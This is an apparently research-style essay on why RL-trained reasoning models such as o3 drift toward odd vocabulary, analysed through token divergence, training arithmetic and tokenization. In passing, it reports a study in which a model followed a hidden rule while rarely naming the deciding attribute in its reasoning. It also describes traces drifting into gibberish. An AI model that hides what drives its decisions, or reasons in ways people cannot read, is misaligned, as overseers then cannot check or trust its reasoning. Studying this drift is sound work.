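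These findings are compatible with Sullivan and Koller's theoretical argument that RLVR permits more language drift than supervised fine-tuning, which they set out to test on three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They use "drift" to mean distance from human language, whereas the token-by-token comparison measures distance from the base model. A model fine-tuned on tidy human solutions may depart from its base at every second token and still write ordinary English. RLVR may change only one token in fifty, but nothing in the reward keeps those changes within ordinary usage. Low divergence from the base model is therefore weak evidence that a trace will stay readable.

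### Swapping the tokens

Meng and colleagues tested whether the small set of changed positions matters by mixing the two models during generation. In one direction, the base model generated the answer, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The base model then continued from that token. In the other direction, the roles were reversed. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B varied between 0.03 and 0.1, so some of the swapped positions fall below the usual cutoff for high divergence.

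| Test | Model writing | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 25.52% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
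| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.47% | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.89% | 32% → under 4.5% |

(The counts leave out swaps where both models happened to draw the same token. With those included, the 38 in the first row becomes 75.)

Swapping thirteen tokens per answer was enough to raise the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 slightly above SimpleRL's. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps. It rose much more slowly when the positions were random, so the choice of positions matters. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same team, tested other ways of choosing them. The most efficient was to replace tokens that training had made much less likely, as shown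 by a strongly negative log ratio. This matched the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10% of tokens, while selecting by KL divergence required clearly more replacements.

Swapping the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers made accuracy collapse, even though most of those tokens were plausible in context and some seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. This weakens one assumption behind the idea that "watchers" beat "observers" by luck, namely that the choice between near-synonyms has no effect on the answer. Two words that mean the same to a reader can lead a model to different continuations, and one of those continuations may score better.

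The experiment doesn't refute the idea, because it changed dozens or hundreds of tokens at once, and many of them may have made no difference. The same technique could test a single word. A researcher would insert "watchers" wherever the base model was about to write "observers", and see whether accuracy rose compared with a swap between two synonyms that had not drifted. The reverse test, removing "watchers" from the trained model's output, would be harder to interpret. By the end of training, the model has had a long time to learn how to continue from "watchers", so removing the word might lower accuracy even if it first spread by chance.

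### Why "the" looks like a drifting word

Meng and colleagues used word clouds to see which words the trained model wrote at high- and low-divergence positions. Common function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations appeared most often at high-divergence positions. The tokens at low-divergence positions were mostly numerals, operators and the fixed parts of mathematical expressions.

"The" is among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but when Meng and colleagues plotted the divergence at every use of "the", nearly all the values were low. Both are true because the word is so common. Suppose a million tokens of traces contain 40,000 uses of "the", with 2% at high-divergence positions, and 400 uses of "watchers", with 30% at such positions. "The" then has 800 high-divergence uses and "watchers" has 120. A word cloud sized by these counts would print "the" more than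 six times as large, although a use of "watchers" is fifteen times as likely to be at a high-divergence position. Monroe and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted word frequencies.

The same word can reflect a change in how the model reasons in one place but not in another. After "at the end of", both models will give "the" a high probability. After "Let's check", the trained model might use "the" to begin a phrase such as "the other case", where the base model would have continued differently. Meng and colleagues conclude that a token's identity doesn't determine whether it diverges, and that its role in the reasoning is probably more important. A list of words is therefore a poor summary of where the change happened.

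This makes drifting words harder to forecast, though perhaps less so than it seems, because the evidence comes from word clouds, which show frequent tokens. "The" fits into thousands of contexts, so its average is a poor guide to any one of them. A base model would probably write "marinade" at few points in a science puzzle, so almost any first use of it there should have a high log ratio. A token's identity may therefore be a better guide for rare words than for common ones. This is a conjecture, but the data to check it already exist for the open models.

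### From positions to words

To compare words, a researcher has to reduce each word's scores from many positions to one number, and the way they are summarized can reverse the ranking. The table gives invented scores for four words, simplified to at most two different values per word.

| Word | Uses | Divergence at those uses | High-divergence uses | Share above 0.1 | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
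| the | 40,000 | 98% at 0.002, 2% at 0.30 | 800 | 2% | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| therefore | 1,000 | all at 0.095 | 0 | 0% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| watchers | 400 | 70% at 0.02, 30% at 0.25 | 120 | 30% | 0.089 | 0.25 |
| vantage | 200 | 88% at 0.01, 12% at 0.60 | 24 | 12% | 0.081 | 0.60 |

Each of the last four columns ranks a different word first. "The" has the highest raw count. "Therefore" has the highest mean because it has changed a little everywhere. "Vantage" has the highest upper percentile because its changes are few but drastic. The ranking in that column depends on the percentile chosen. At the 99th percentile, "the" would overtake "watchers". "Watchers" has the largest share above the threshold. No occurrence of "therefore" exceeds that threshold, but all of them would exceed a threshold of 0.09.

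The upper percentile is probably the most useful for spotting repurposed words, since a new sense begins in a minority of uses. The share seems a reasonable default for overall drift, provided that it is reported with the word's number of uses. A word that occurs three times, always at high-divergence positions, has a share of 100%, so rare words can again top the list. Resampling whole prompts, as with word counts, shows how reliable the share is.

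All these scores are also flawed because Jensen-Shannon divergence is computed for a position, and whichever word appears there gets the score. In the worked example, training cut the probability of "observers" from 0.6 to 0.2, but the word still receives the full 0.205 whenever the trained model writes it. The log ratio fixes this because its sign shows whether training made the word more or less likely. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates*, the tokens with the highest log ratios included "combine", "break" and "simplify", along with some connecting words.

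The log ratio also needs a baseline, because its average over the trained model's own text is the KL divergence, which is never negative. A typical word in those traces will therefore score above zero even if training did not affect that word in particular. On text written by the base model, a typical word will score below zero for the same reason. Huang and colleagues' plots show this pattern, with a tail of positive values on the trained model's text and a tail of negative values on the base model's. Scoring a word on both kinds of text gives a fairer picture.

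Another option is to subtract the base model's probability for "watchers" from the trained model's at every position, whatever word was actually written there, and add up the differences. The position in the example contributes 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Over a million tokens, the sum is the number of extra uses that come from a changed preference with the text held fixed. If the trained model uses "watchers" 400 times per million tokens and the sum is 250, the base model would be expected to use it 150 times at the same positions. In its own traces, the base model uses it only twice per million tokens. Most of the difference between 150 and 2 comes from the contexts that the trained model creates.

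The method may also help with words whose counts haven't changed. If "scoreboard" is as frequent as before but has a new meaning, it will appear in sentences where the base model would have been unlikely to use it, and its log ratios should rise. Labellers could use these ratios to decide which uses to read first, though the ratios would not show what the new meaning is.

### When the odd word is already in the trace

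This method can miss drift in words that a trace repeats, although this limit is inferred and none of the studies above measures it. The base model's probabilities depend on the text so far, which the trained model wrote. Once a trace contains "watchers" several times, the base model will also give "watchers" a high probability. The two models then agree, so the comparison shows little or no drift where the drifted word is most frequent.

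There is good evidence for the mechanism, at least. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that in English Wikipedia, the more often a word has appeared in a stretch of text, the more likely it is to appear again, and argues that models learn this pattern from such text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) shows that as a model repeated a sentence, the probability of the word "located" rose almost without interruption. Lin and colleagues' chatbot and base model also grew more alike as an answer went on. The same effect could partly explain why divergence falls after the start of Meng and colleagues' traces, though early decisions about the approach would also produce that fall.

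The understatement could be large. Suppose "watchers" occurs ten times in a trace and the trained model gives it a probability of 0.7 each time. The base model gives it 0.1 at first, then 0.3, then 0.5, and 0.7 from the fourth use on. If we count every other word as a single alternative, the divergences are 0.205, 0.082, 0.021 and then zero. The mean over all ten uses is 0.031, and only the first use passes the threshold. For a phrase repeated as often as o3 repeats "they parted disclaim marinade", a mean over all uses might show hardly any drift.

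The simplest remedy is to score only the first use of each word in each trace, which restores the 0.205 in the example. This is only a partial fix, because other odd words may have come before. By the time a trace reaches "they parted disclaim", the context already contains text unlike anything a person would write, so the base model's probabilities for the next word may be unusual for reasons unrelated to "marinade". Scoring only first uses also leaves less data, often a single score per trace.

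A researcher can also edit the trace, replacing the earlier uses of "watchers" with "observers" before scoring a later one. Another option is to have both models score traces that the base model wrote, where the odd vocabulary has never appeared. If the trained model still gives "watchers" a higher probability than the base model does in these traces, its own earlier wording can't be the reason. However, the base model may seldom write the kind of passage in which the trained model would use the word.

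## Does a word's probability in the base model predict drift?

A word that is already likely in the base model should have more chances to be reinforced but less room to become more likely, so it isn't clear whether a higher base probability leads to more drift or less.

### Rare words and unlikely words

A word's frequency in the base model's traces is its base probability averaged over every position, so two words with the same frequency can have very different probabilities at particular positions. Suppose two words each occur twice per million tokens. The first has a probability of 0.2 at ten positions in every million and almost zero elsewhere, so a model that reaches such a position a hundred times will write it about twenty times. The second has a probability of 0.000002 everywhere, so it appears at random and seldom twice in the same kind of place.

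A useful predictor should therefore use a word's base-model probability at the positions where the word is most likely, for example the average over its hundred likeliest positions in a sample of traces. Corpus frequency, which most work on human language change uses, is a poor substitute.

### Likely words move faster

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

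p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Now take a single position, and let A_v be the average advantage of the attempts that write token v there. When the model draws v, the basic training step raises z_v in proportion to A_v(1 − p_v). When it draws some other token u, the step lowers z_v in proportion to A_u p_v. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives

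average change in z_v ∝ p_v (A_v − Ā)

where Ā is the average advantage over all the tokens the model might write there. If Ā is zero, the logit moves at a rate of p_v × A_v. At equal advantage, a token at 0.3 moves 100 times faster than one at 0.003.

The difference arises because the model writes the rare token a hundredth as often as the common one, although the rare token's logit gets a slightly larger update each time (0.997 of the advantage against 0.7). Raising a rare token's logit by 0.01 also raises its probability by about 1% of its current value. Since both the frequency of updates and their effect are proportional to the token's probability, that probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. Doubling from 0.001 therefore takes about ten times as long as doubling from 0.01.

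In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) derive a similar dependence for a much simpler learner, which keeps a table of the estimated reward for each message. On average, each estimate changes at a rate proportional to the probability of sending that message.

The formula assumes that training can adjust each logit at each position separately. In a real model, all positions share the same parameters, so reinforcing "watchers" in one sentence changes its probability in others. Training software also rescales the steps, and some methods don't use a shared advantage. *STARE* (2026), for example, adjusts the advantage of selected tokens according to how improbable they were. The factor of 100 therefore indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size.

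It also describes an average over unlimited attempts. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per round, or 8,192 traces. If every trace reached our position once, a token with probability 0.003 would appear about 25 times per round. A token at 0.00001 would appear about once in twelve rounds, so its drift would depend on whether the few traces containing it happened to succeed.

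### Common words have less room to rise

Some developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form. Each trace's probability is its base probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the total is one. Adding up all the traces that continue from a given position gives the rule for a single token:

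new probability of w = base probability of w × F(w) / F̄

Here F(w) is the average of exp(reward / β) over the base model's continuations after w, and F̄ is the average of F over all tokens, weighted by base probability. The rewards that follow the word determine the factor by which its base probability is multiplied.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the factor is easy to work out. If s(w) is the chance that the base model reaches the right answer after writing w, then

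F(w) = 1 + s(w) × (exp(1/β) − 1)

Suppose the base model succeeds 30% of the time after "watchers" and 25% after "observers". With β at 0.5, F is 2.92 for "watchers" and 2.60 for "observers", so training raises the probability of "watchers" by 12% relative to that of "observers". Weakening the penalty widens this gap, but it can never exceed 20%, because the ratio of the success rates is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2.

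Under that limit, a word can become 100 times as likely at one position only if the base model succeeds at least 100 times as often after writing it as it does on average there. This requires an average success rate of 1% or less. A very large rise in a word's probability must therefore come from extremely hard problems, a change in the text around the word, or training that doesn't settle at this optimum.

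Under any training method, a token's probability also can't exceed 1, so it can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by its base probability. A token at 0.5 can at most double, while one at 0.001 could rise a thousandfold. Even well below these limits, the same increase in log-odds multiplies a smaller probability by more. Raising the log-odds by 2 takes a token from 0.5 to 0.88, a factor of 1.8, and another from 0.001 to 0.0073, a factor of 7.3.

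A list that ranks drifting words by ratio will therefore favour words with low base probabilities, even if training affects all words alike. A test of base probability as a predictor should measure drift in log-odds, because otherwise the result will largely reflect the arithmetic of ratios.

The formula for the optimum assumes that there is a penalty, that it is measured against the base model, and that training runs long enough to reach the optimum. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out because a model that learns to write long traces can move far from its starting point anyway. OpenAI hasn't published the training settings for o3.

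### Clipping holds back rare words in each round

GRPO and DAPO work in rounds. In each round, the model writes a batch of traces, and the program takes several training steps on that batch. Clipping keeps these steps from changing token probabilities too much. The program compares each token's current probability with its probability at the start of the round. If the token belongs to a successful trace and the ratio has passed a limit, usually 1.2, the token contributes nothing further in that round.

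With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token that starts at 0.01 stops at about 0.012. A token at 0.9 is unaffected, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* uses these two examples to argue that clipping mostly restrains unlikely tokens, and reports that the tokens that hit the limit in its run had an average probability below 0.2. That average is low partly because a token above 0.83 can't rise by 20%. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28, although *UP* (2026) points out that a token at 0.01 still stops at 0.0128. *BandPO* (2026) gives the general rule that the largest permitted rise is proportional to the old probability.

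Over a whole run, clipping is less of an obstacle than these figures suggest, because the starting point moves up every round. To go from 0.001 to 0.1, a token needs

log 100 / log 1.2 = 25.3

so 26 rounds at the limit would be enough, or 19 with a limit of 1.28. Runs often last for hundreds of rounds. The calculation assumes that the token reaches the limit every time, which requires the model to write it in successful traces in every round. For a rare token, that is the harder condition to meet.

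A token's probability can still move past the clipping limit. Clipping stops the token from contributing to the update only once it has passed the limit, so one large step can take it beyond. Updates from other tokens can do the same through shared parameters. Some methods, such as *DCPO* (2025), deliberately loosen the limit for rare tokens. Anyone forecasting drift from base probability therefore needs to know which clipping rule the developer used.

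### Words in the middle may drift most

Likely words move faster, but their probability can grow by a smaller factor, so the largest ratios should belong to words of intermediate probability. The table gives the ratios for an invented case in which a word competes with a single alternative, attempts that use the word succeed more often by the same margin in every row, and there is no clipping or penalty. Training lasts just long enough for a word that starts at a probability of 0.01 to reach 0.1.

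| Base probability | After training | Ratio | After ten times as much training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 3.3 | over 0.99 | 3.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.98 | 33 | over 0.99 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | over 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 0.018 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.00011 | 1.1 |

The five words are equally useful and differ only in their starting probabilities. In the shorter run, the word starting at 0.03 has the largest ratio, and the word starting at 0.001 hardly changes. With ten times as much training, the word starting at 0.01 has the largest ratio, and the word starting at 0.001 has begun to rise quickly.

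If real training behaves anything like this, the correlation between base probability and drift could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which words are included and how long the run lasts. Comparing drift across bands of base probability would be a better test. No published study appears to have done this, so the hump in the middle is still only a theoretical prediction.

### Where the trained model's choices came from

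The closest evidence is in *Sparse but Critical*, where Meng and colleagues looked up the base-model rank of the trained model's most probable token at each high-divergence position. About 30% of these tokens already ranked first in the base model, so training had changed their probability but not their rank. Over 80% under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL were in the base model's top three.

Under DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's first choices at these positions had a base-model probability below 0.01, and under SimpleRL almost none did. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or more at any one position, so about 95% of DAPO's first choices came from 100 or fewer candidates, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Base probability is therefore an excellent guide to which tokens could become the trained model's first choice at a given position.

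The base model's ranking is less useful for predicting a vocabulary. The top three tokens change from one position to the next, so over a million positions most ordinary words will be in the top three somewhere. The ranking also doesn't show which of the three will become more common. If the base model ranks "observers" first, "monitors" second and "watchers" third, any of them could plausibly do so.

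The 5% figure may also understate how often unlikely words rise. It counts only tokens that became the trained model's first choice, so it would miss a word whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.1 but only reached second place. Even 5% could be a lot of text. If one token in twenty is at a high-divergence position, 5% of those positions is 2,500 per million tokens, enough for several words as common as "watchers" in the earlier invented example, which reached 400 per million.

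As expected, the looser of the two clip limits that Meng and colleagues compared substantially increased the share of first choices that had a very low probability in the base model. It also led to more changes at positions where the base model had been confident, whereas changes under the tighter limit were concentrated where it had been unsure. At least under tight clipping, a word may therefore be more likely to drift where the base model is unsure than where it has the same probability but sits behind a strong favourite.

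With the tighter limit, some tokens also rose from far down the base model's ranking to third place in the trained model's. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is only weak evidence against clipping's effect on rare tokens. The trained model put most of its probability on one or two tokens, so a third-ranked token could still have had almost no probability.

The model fine-tuned on R1's traces raised tokens with low base probabilities more often than the DAPO model did. This fits the argument about opportunity, because example texts can contain words that the base model would almost never write.

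### Would longer training reach rarer words?

The study's runs were probably much shorter than o3's, and words that seem stable after a short run may not have had time to rise. In the invented example in the table above, the word at 0.001 gains 10% in the shorter run, which a word count would probably miss, but rises eighteenfold in the longer one.

The formula for the logits predicts that when unlikely tokens become likely, change at a few positions starts slowly and then speeds up. The widening gap between the most-changed positions and the rest in Meng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run is compatible with this prediction. But other explanations also fit, since useful tokens at important decisions would widen the gap too, whatever their starting probability.

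The 8-billion-parameter model that trained for nearly twice as long is only weak evidence about rare words, because under the model used for the table, doubling the length of training extends drift only to words about half as likely. A run ten or a hundred times as long would be a much better test.

Long training could also make a rare word more common in a way that the table leaves out. The word might first become more frequent in one kind of sentence, where the base model gives it a fairly high probability, and then spread to others through the shared parameters. For example, "vantage" is natural in "from this vantage point" but strange in "inspect vantage of conversation". If it spread this way, its base probability in the strange phrase would predict its drift poorly, and its base probability in the natural phrase would be a better predictor. This is conjecture, but researchers could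 test it using checkpoints from a long run on an open model.

### How a useless word could rise

Some of o3's words may not help at all, although we have assumed so far that a drifting word helps a little. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many patterns in reasoning traces persist because they were correlated with high rewards earlier in training, whether or not they caused them, and nothing has since removed them.

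The main evidence comes from a loan-approval task. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to follow a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to follow such rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. For *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi then made the trained model answer without writing any reasoning. The share of its decisions that matched the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original instructions, and to 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning.

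The post concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion seems too strong, because the reasoning may have contributed to the model's accuracy. If half the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50%, so the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The task is also simple enough that the model could plausibly do it without a trace, which is much less likely for the problems that o3 trained on.

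A more basic difficulty is that going along with success isn't enough to make a word spread. Suppose the model solves a problem 26% of the time overall, but 50% of the time once it has found a certain mistake, and suppose it writes "marinade" with a probability of 0.01 just after finding the mistake. The word has no effect on the answer. Traces that contain it will still succeed more often than average, and each use will have an average advantage of +0.24. But so will every other word at that position. In 1% of cases, the model writes "marinade" and its logit rises in proportion to 0.99 × 0.24. In the other 99%, the model writes something else and the logit of "marinade" falls in proportion to 0.01 × 0.24. The average change is

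0.01 × 0.99 × 0.24 − 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0

A useless word gains no probability on average. Training raises the probability of every token in a successful trace, but the probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising one token lowers others.

It can still rise for other reasons. One is luck, since no run has enough attempts for the two terms to cancel exactly. Another is that parameters are shared, so training that strengthens a general habit, such as starting a fresh line of thought after getting stuck, may also strengthen the odd words the model tends to write when it does so. A word may also have helped early on and become redundant later, which is the case "vestigial" describes best.

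The way the algorithm averages over tokens can favour useless words too. The original GRPO averages within each trace before averaging over traces, so each token in a long trace counts for less. If a nonsense word appears once in a successful trace of 2,000 tokens and once in a failed trace of 16,000, and the two advantages are equal in size, the penalty is only an eighth of the reward. *DAPO* reports that overly long traces often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that this averaging failed to penalize them effectively. It weights every token equally instead, which added only about one percentage point of accuracy but made training more stable.

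The late rise of gibberish in Meta's Code World Model (CWM) suggests that this can happen in practice. Meta saw it especially in software-engineering tasks where the model acts over many steps. The rise shows that predictions about a word's future from an early checkpoint can be wrong. It doesn't show whether the surviving gibberish was useless, because the model might have learned to make some use of it.

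One commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* doubted that leftovers would survive in a model trained only on final answers with a penalty for long traces. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove them. Such a penalty might well discourage "marinade", which adds tokens without adding anything a reader can detect, but it wouldn't discourage using "watchers" in place of "observers" if both are the same number of tokens.

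The loan study also suggests that drift may be easier to predict from whether mentioning the relevant attribute goes along with correct answers before training than from base probability alone. The study varied the hidden rule and found that training tended to make the model mention the attribute more when mentions had gone along with correct answers, and less when they had gone along with wrong ones. For example, mentioning an applicant's income usually leads the model to favour the higher earner, which helps if the rule is to approve people with a positive net income and hurts if the rule is the reverse.

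The same measurement would work for words. A researcher could sample the base model's attempts at the training problems and compare the success rates of traces with and without "watchers". As the "marinade" example shows, that comparison alone could mislead, so it would be safer to stop traces where the word might appear, insert either "watchers" or "observers", and let the base model finish. The researcher could then use the difference in success rates to estimate the factor in the formula for the optimum before any training.

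### A small cost for unusual words

When two words are equally useful, a weak preference for the conventional one may be enough to decide between them. Calvano and colleagues report a similar result from simulations in which a learner observes a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who acts on the message. Any message could come to stand for any number, so many vocabularies would work equally well. When they added a small penalty for departing from a natural vocabulary, in which each message names its number, the learner settled on that vocabulary. It did the same when some receivers always took messages at face value.

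They mention this only briefly and give no figures, and a learner that fills in a small table is very different from a language model. In their main setting, the learner also eventually gives equal probabilities to messages that earn the same reward, whereas the basic training step for a language model leaves the probabilities of such words where earlier rounds put them. But the formula for the penalized optimum leads to a similar conclusion. If "watchers" and "observers" are equally useful, F is the same for both, and their probabilities return to the base model's proportions however weak the penalty is. With a very weak penalty, though, training might end long before that happens.

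Researchers could test this on an open model by training it twice on the same problems, once with a small penalty for diverging from the base model and once without, and tracking how often it uses each word in sets of near-synonyms. If most drift is between words that work equally well, the penalty should keep the synonyms close to their original proportions with little loss of accuracy. If "watchers" becomes more common in both runs, it probably helps the model in a way that "observers" doesn't.

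## Does tokenization predict drift?

The calculations so far have treated each word as a single token. But tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split many words into pieces, and some readers of o3's traces suspect that this affects which words drift.

### Why some words are one token

Nearly all language models get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that translation software could handle words outside a fixed list. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text into a new symbol, until the list reaches a chosen size.

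Their toy sample contains "newest" six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. "E" and "s" occur together nine times, so they merge first, and "es" then merges with "t". The next two merges build "low", which occurs seven times if we include the start of "lower". Three more complete "newest". After seven merges, "newest" and "low" are single tokens, while "lower" is still three pieces (low, e, r) and "widest" is four (w, i, d, est). (This leaves out a symbol that the original version adds to mark the end of a word.)

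Modern tokenizers first cut the text into words, then merge bytes within each word, so no merge can join two words. A word's token usually includes the space before it, and some tokenizers also allow a punctuation mark in place of that space. The pieces of a word need not match its meaningful parts. Teaching slides from San Diego State University show GPT-4o's tokenizer splitting "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "est", "ablishment", "arian" and "ism".

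### One choice or several

In the basic training step, reward does not raise the probability of a one-token word more directly than that of a longer word, even though the model must choose several tokens in a row to produce the longer word.

Suppose that two words each have a probability of 0.001 at some position. One is a single token. The other has two pieces, the first with a probability of 0.002 and the second following it half the time. Attempts that use either word have an average advantage of a, and everything else averages about zero. By the rule for logits, the single token's logit rises at a rate of 0.001 × a. The first piece of the split word is twice as likely, but only half the attempts that write it go on to complete the word, so its rate is

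0.002 × a/2 = 0.001 × a

which is the same. Training also raises the second piece above 0.5, so the split word gains slightly faster overall. Clipping points the same way, because the limit applies to each token separately. Two pieces that each rise by 20% in a round raise the whole word by 44%.

The comparison assumes that both words start with the same probability. Split words are usually rarer, because tokenizers give common words their own token, so a simple correlation between token count and drift could just reflect base probability.

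Real networks may still favour one-token words because each token has its own embedding, a list of numbers that the model compares with its internal state at each position to compute the token's logit. Training can therefore make a one-token word more likely everywhere by adjusting its embedding. The tokens of a split word also appear in other words, which limits how far training can adjust their embeddings to favour that word. A length penalty would favour single tokens too, but replacing a three-token word with a one-token synonym shortens a 5,000-token trace by only 0.04%.

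### The case of "overshadow"

In a forum discussion of o3's traces, one commenter suggested that words like "marinade" and "overshadow" work as padding, without ordinary meaning or grammar. Another objected that the traces also contain "overshadows" and "disclaimers", which do fit their sentences. The first commenter replied that these are different tokens. "Overshadow", with its leading space, is one token (id 183289), while "overshadows" is three tokens, "overs", "had" and "ows" (ids 23473, 26355 and 1513). If so, the two forms share no tokens, and one could drift without the other.

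The comment misprints the text of token 183289 as "overshadows", which, according to the same comment, takes three tokens. The typo is probably harmless, because the three-token split is the expected result of the merge rules. A tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, and "ows" has a low id, so "ow" and "s" join early. After that, no later merge can build "overshadow" from the letters before the "s". The ids are still worth checking before relying on them, which takes a few lines of code with OpenAI's public tokenizer library.

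The commenter wasn't sure whether "disclaimers" splits into "disclaimer" plus "s" or "disclaim" plus "ers". The second seems more likely because "ers" has a low id, 409. If so, "disclaimers" contains the token that drifted, and the two could become more frequent together without any link in meaning.

The other commenter replied that related forms may become more common because they share a meaning. If the model has given "overshadow" an unusual sense, other forms of the word should become more likely too, however the tokenizer splits them. As an example of this sense, the commenter had quoted "This overshadows user instruction", where "overrides" would be more natural. The first commenter thought this use was normal.

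If drift affects individual tokens, "overshadow" should become more frequent on its own, but if it affects whole words, "overshadows" and "overshadowed" should become more frequent too. The published traces somewhat support the word-level view, since OpenAI's own examples of words from degenerate reasoning include "overshadows", the three-token form. A proper test would count each form separately at every checkpoint. It should also count by token, because the commenter lists "—they", with its dash, as another of o3's odd tokens, and a word count would record that as "they".

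### What a high id means

The ids may also show how common a word is. Byte-pair encoding always merges the most frequent remaining pair, so the order of the merges reveals frequencies in the tokenizer's sample text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this order to estimate what text companies had fitted their tokenizers on. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that this information requires the ordered list of merges, not just the vocabulary.

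In OpenAI's tokenizers, a token's id is also its place in that order. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, GPT-4o and o4-mini use a tokenizer called o200k, and outside accounts say o3 does too. *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer* (Yesilyurt, 2026), a post on a marketing blog, counts 199,998 mergeable tokens in o200k. "Overshadow" is therefore in the last 9% and "disclaim", at 177083, in the last 12%. For comparison, "telecommunications" is at 106123 and "disproportionately" at 197767. Both of o3's words seem to have been barely common enough to get their own tokens.

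The ids are only a rough guide to frequency, though. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and the model may have been trained on a different mixture. A token's id also reflects only the occurrences that earlier merges left over. For example, Sennrich and colleagues mention the symbol "safeguar", which never appeared in their processed text because every instance was merged into "safeguard".

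### Six out of six

The first commenter treats six of o3's odd words as single tokens: "disclaim", "marinade", "parted", "illusions", "vantage" and "overshadow". The comments give ids for only two of them. If all six are single tokens, how surprising that is depends on the share of comparable words that are also single tokens. The probability that six random words would all be single tokens is 0.53 (0.9⁶) if that share is 90%, and 0.016 (0.5⁶) if it is 50%.

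The only published figures found for the share of words that are single tokens are Yesilyurt's, and they vary widely by field. All the programming words tested were single tokens, compared with 70% in news, 50% in finance, 40% in medicine and 30% in law. The post doesn't include the full word lists, but the round figures suggest they were short. None of the lists was matched to o3's words for word length or frequency.

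"Overshadows" weakens the case further. The table adds it as a seventh word, which makes the count six out of seven.

| Share of comparable words that are single tokens | Chance of six out of six | Chance of at least six out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0007 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.85 |

These probabilities wrongly treat the words as independent. Most of the counted uses of "marinade" are in a phrase that also contains "parted" and "disclaim", and "overshadow" and "overshadows" are forms of the same verb. Selection is also a problem. When the objector brought up "overshadows" and "disclaimers", the commenter answered that these were not weird tokens in the relevant sense. If only single tokens can join the list, a result of six out of six is guaranteed.

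Even if drifting words are single tokens more often than other words, that wouldn't explain why the model drifted toward "vantage" rather than its synonyms. "View" and "perspective" are much more common words, so each almost certainly has its own token. Token count can at best rule out some rare words.

The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation either. A researcher who had studied o3's traces reported in the forum discussion that gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, didn't show the odd vocabulary. The model's tokenizer differs from o200k only in the special tokens that mark the parts of a chat.

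### Under-trained tokens

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so some tokens hardly occur in training. The model may behave strangely when one of these appears in its input. Researchers call them under-trained or glitch tokens, and the best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to *SmartyHeaderCode*, a forum post about such tokens, it was a single token in the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and caused odd behaviour. The newer tokenizer splits it into five common tokens, and GPT-4 handles it without trouble. The models differ in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that how the tokenizer splits a string can affect how a model handles it.

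Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, detected these tokens automatically. Many training programs steadily shrink parameters that receive no other updates, so a token that never appears in the text can end up with an embedding close to zero. They ranked tokens by this and similar signs, then gave the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to write almost any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability was still below 1%. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In the open model OLMo, whose training text is public, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text.

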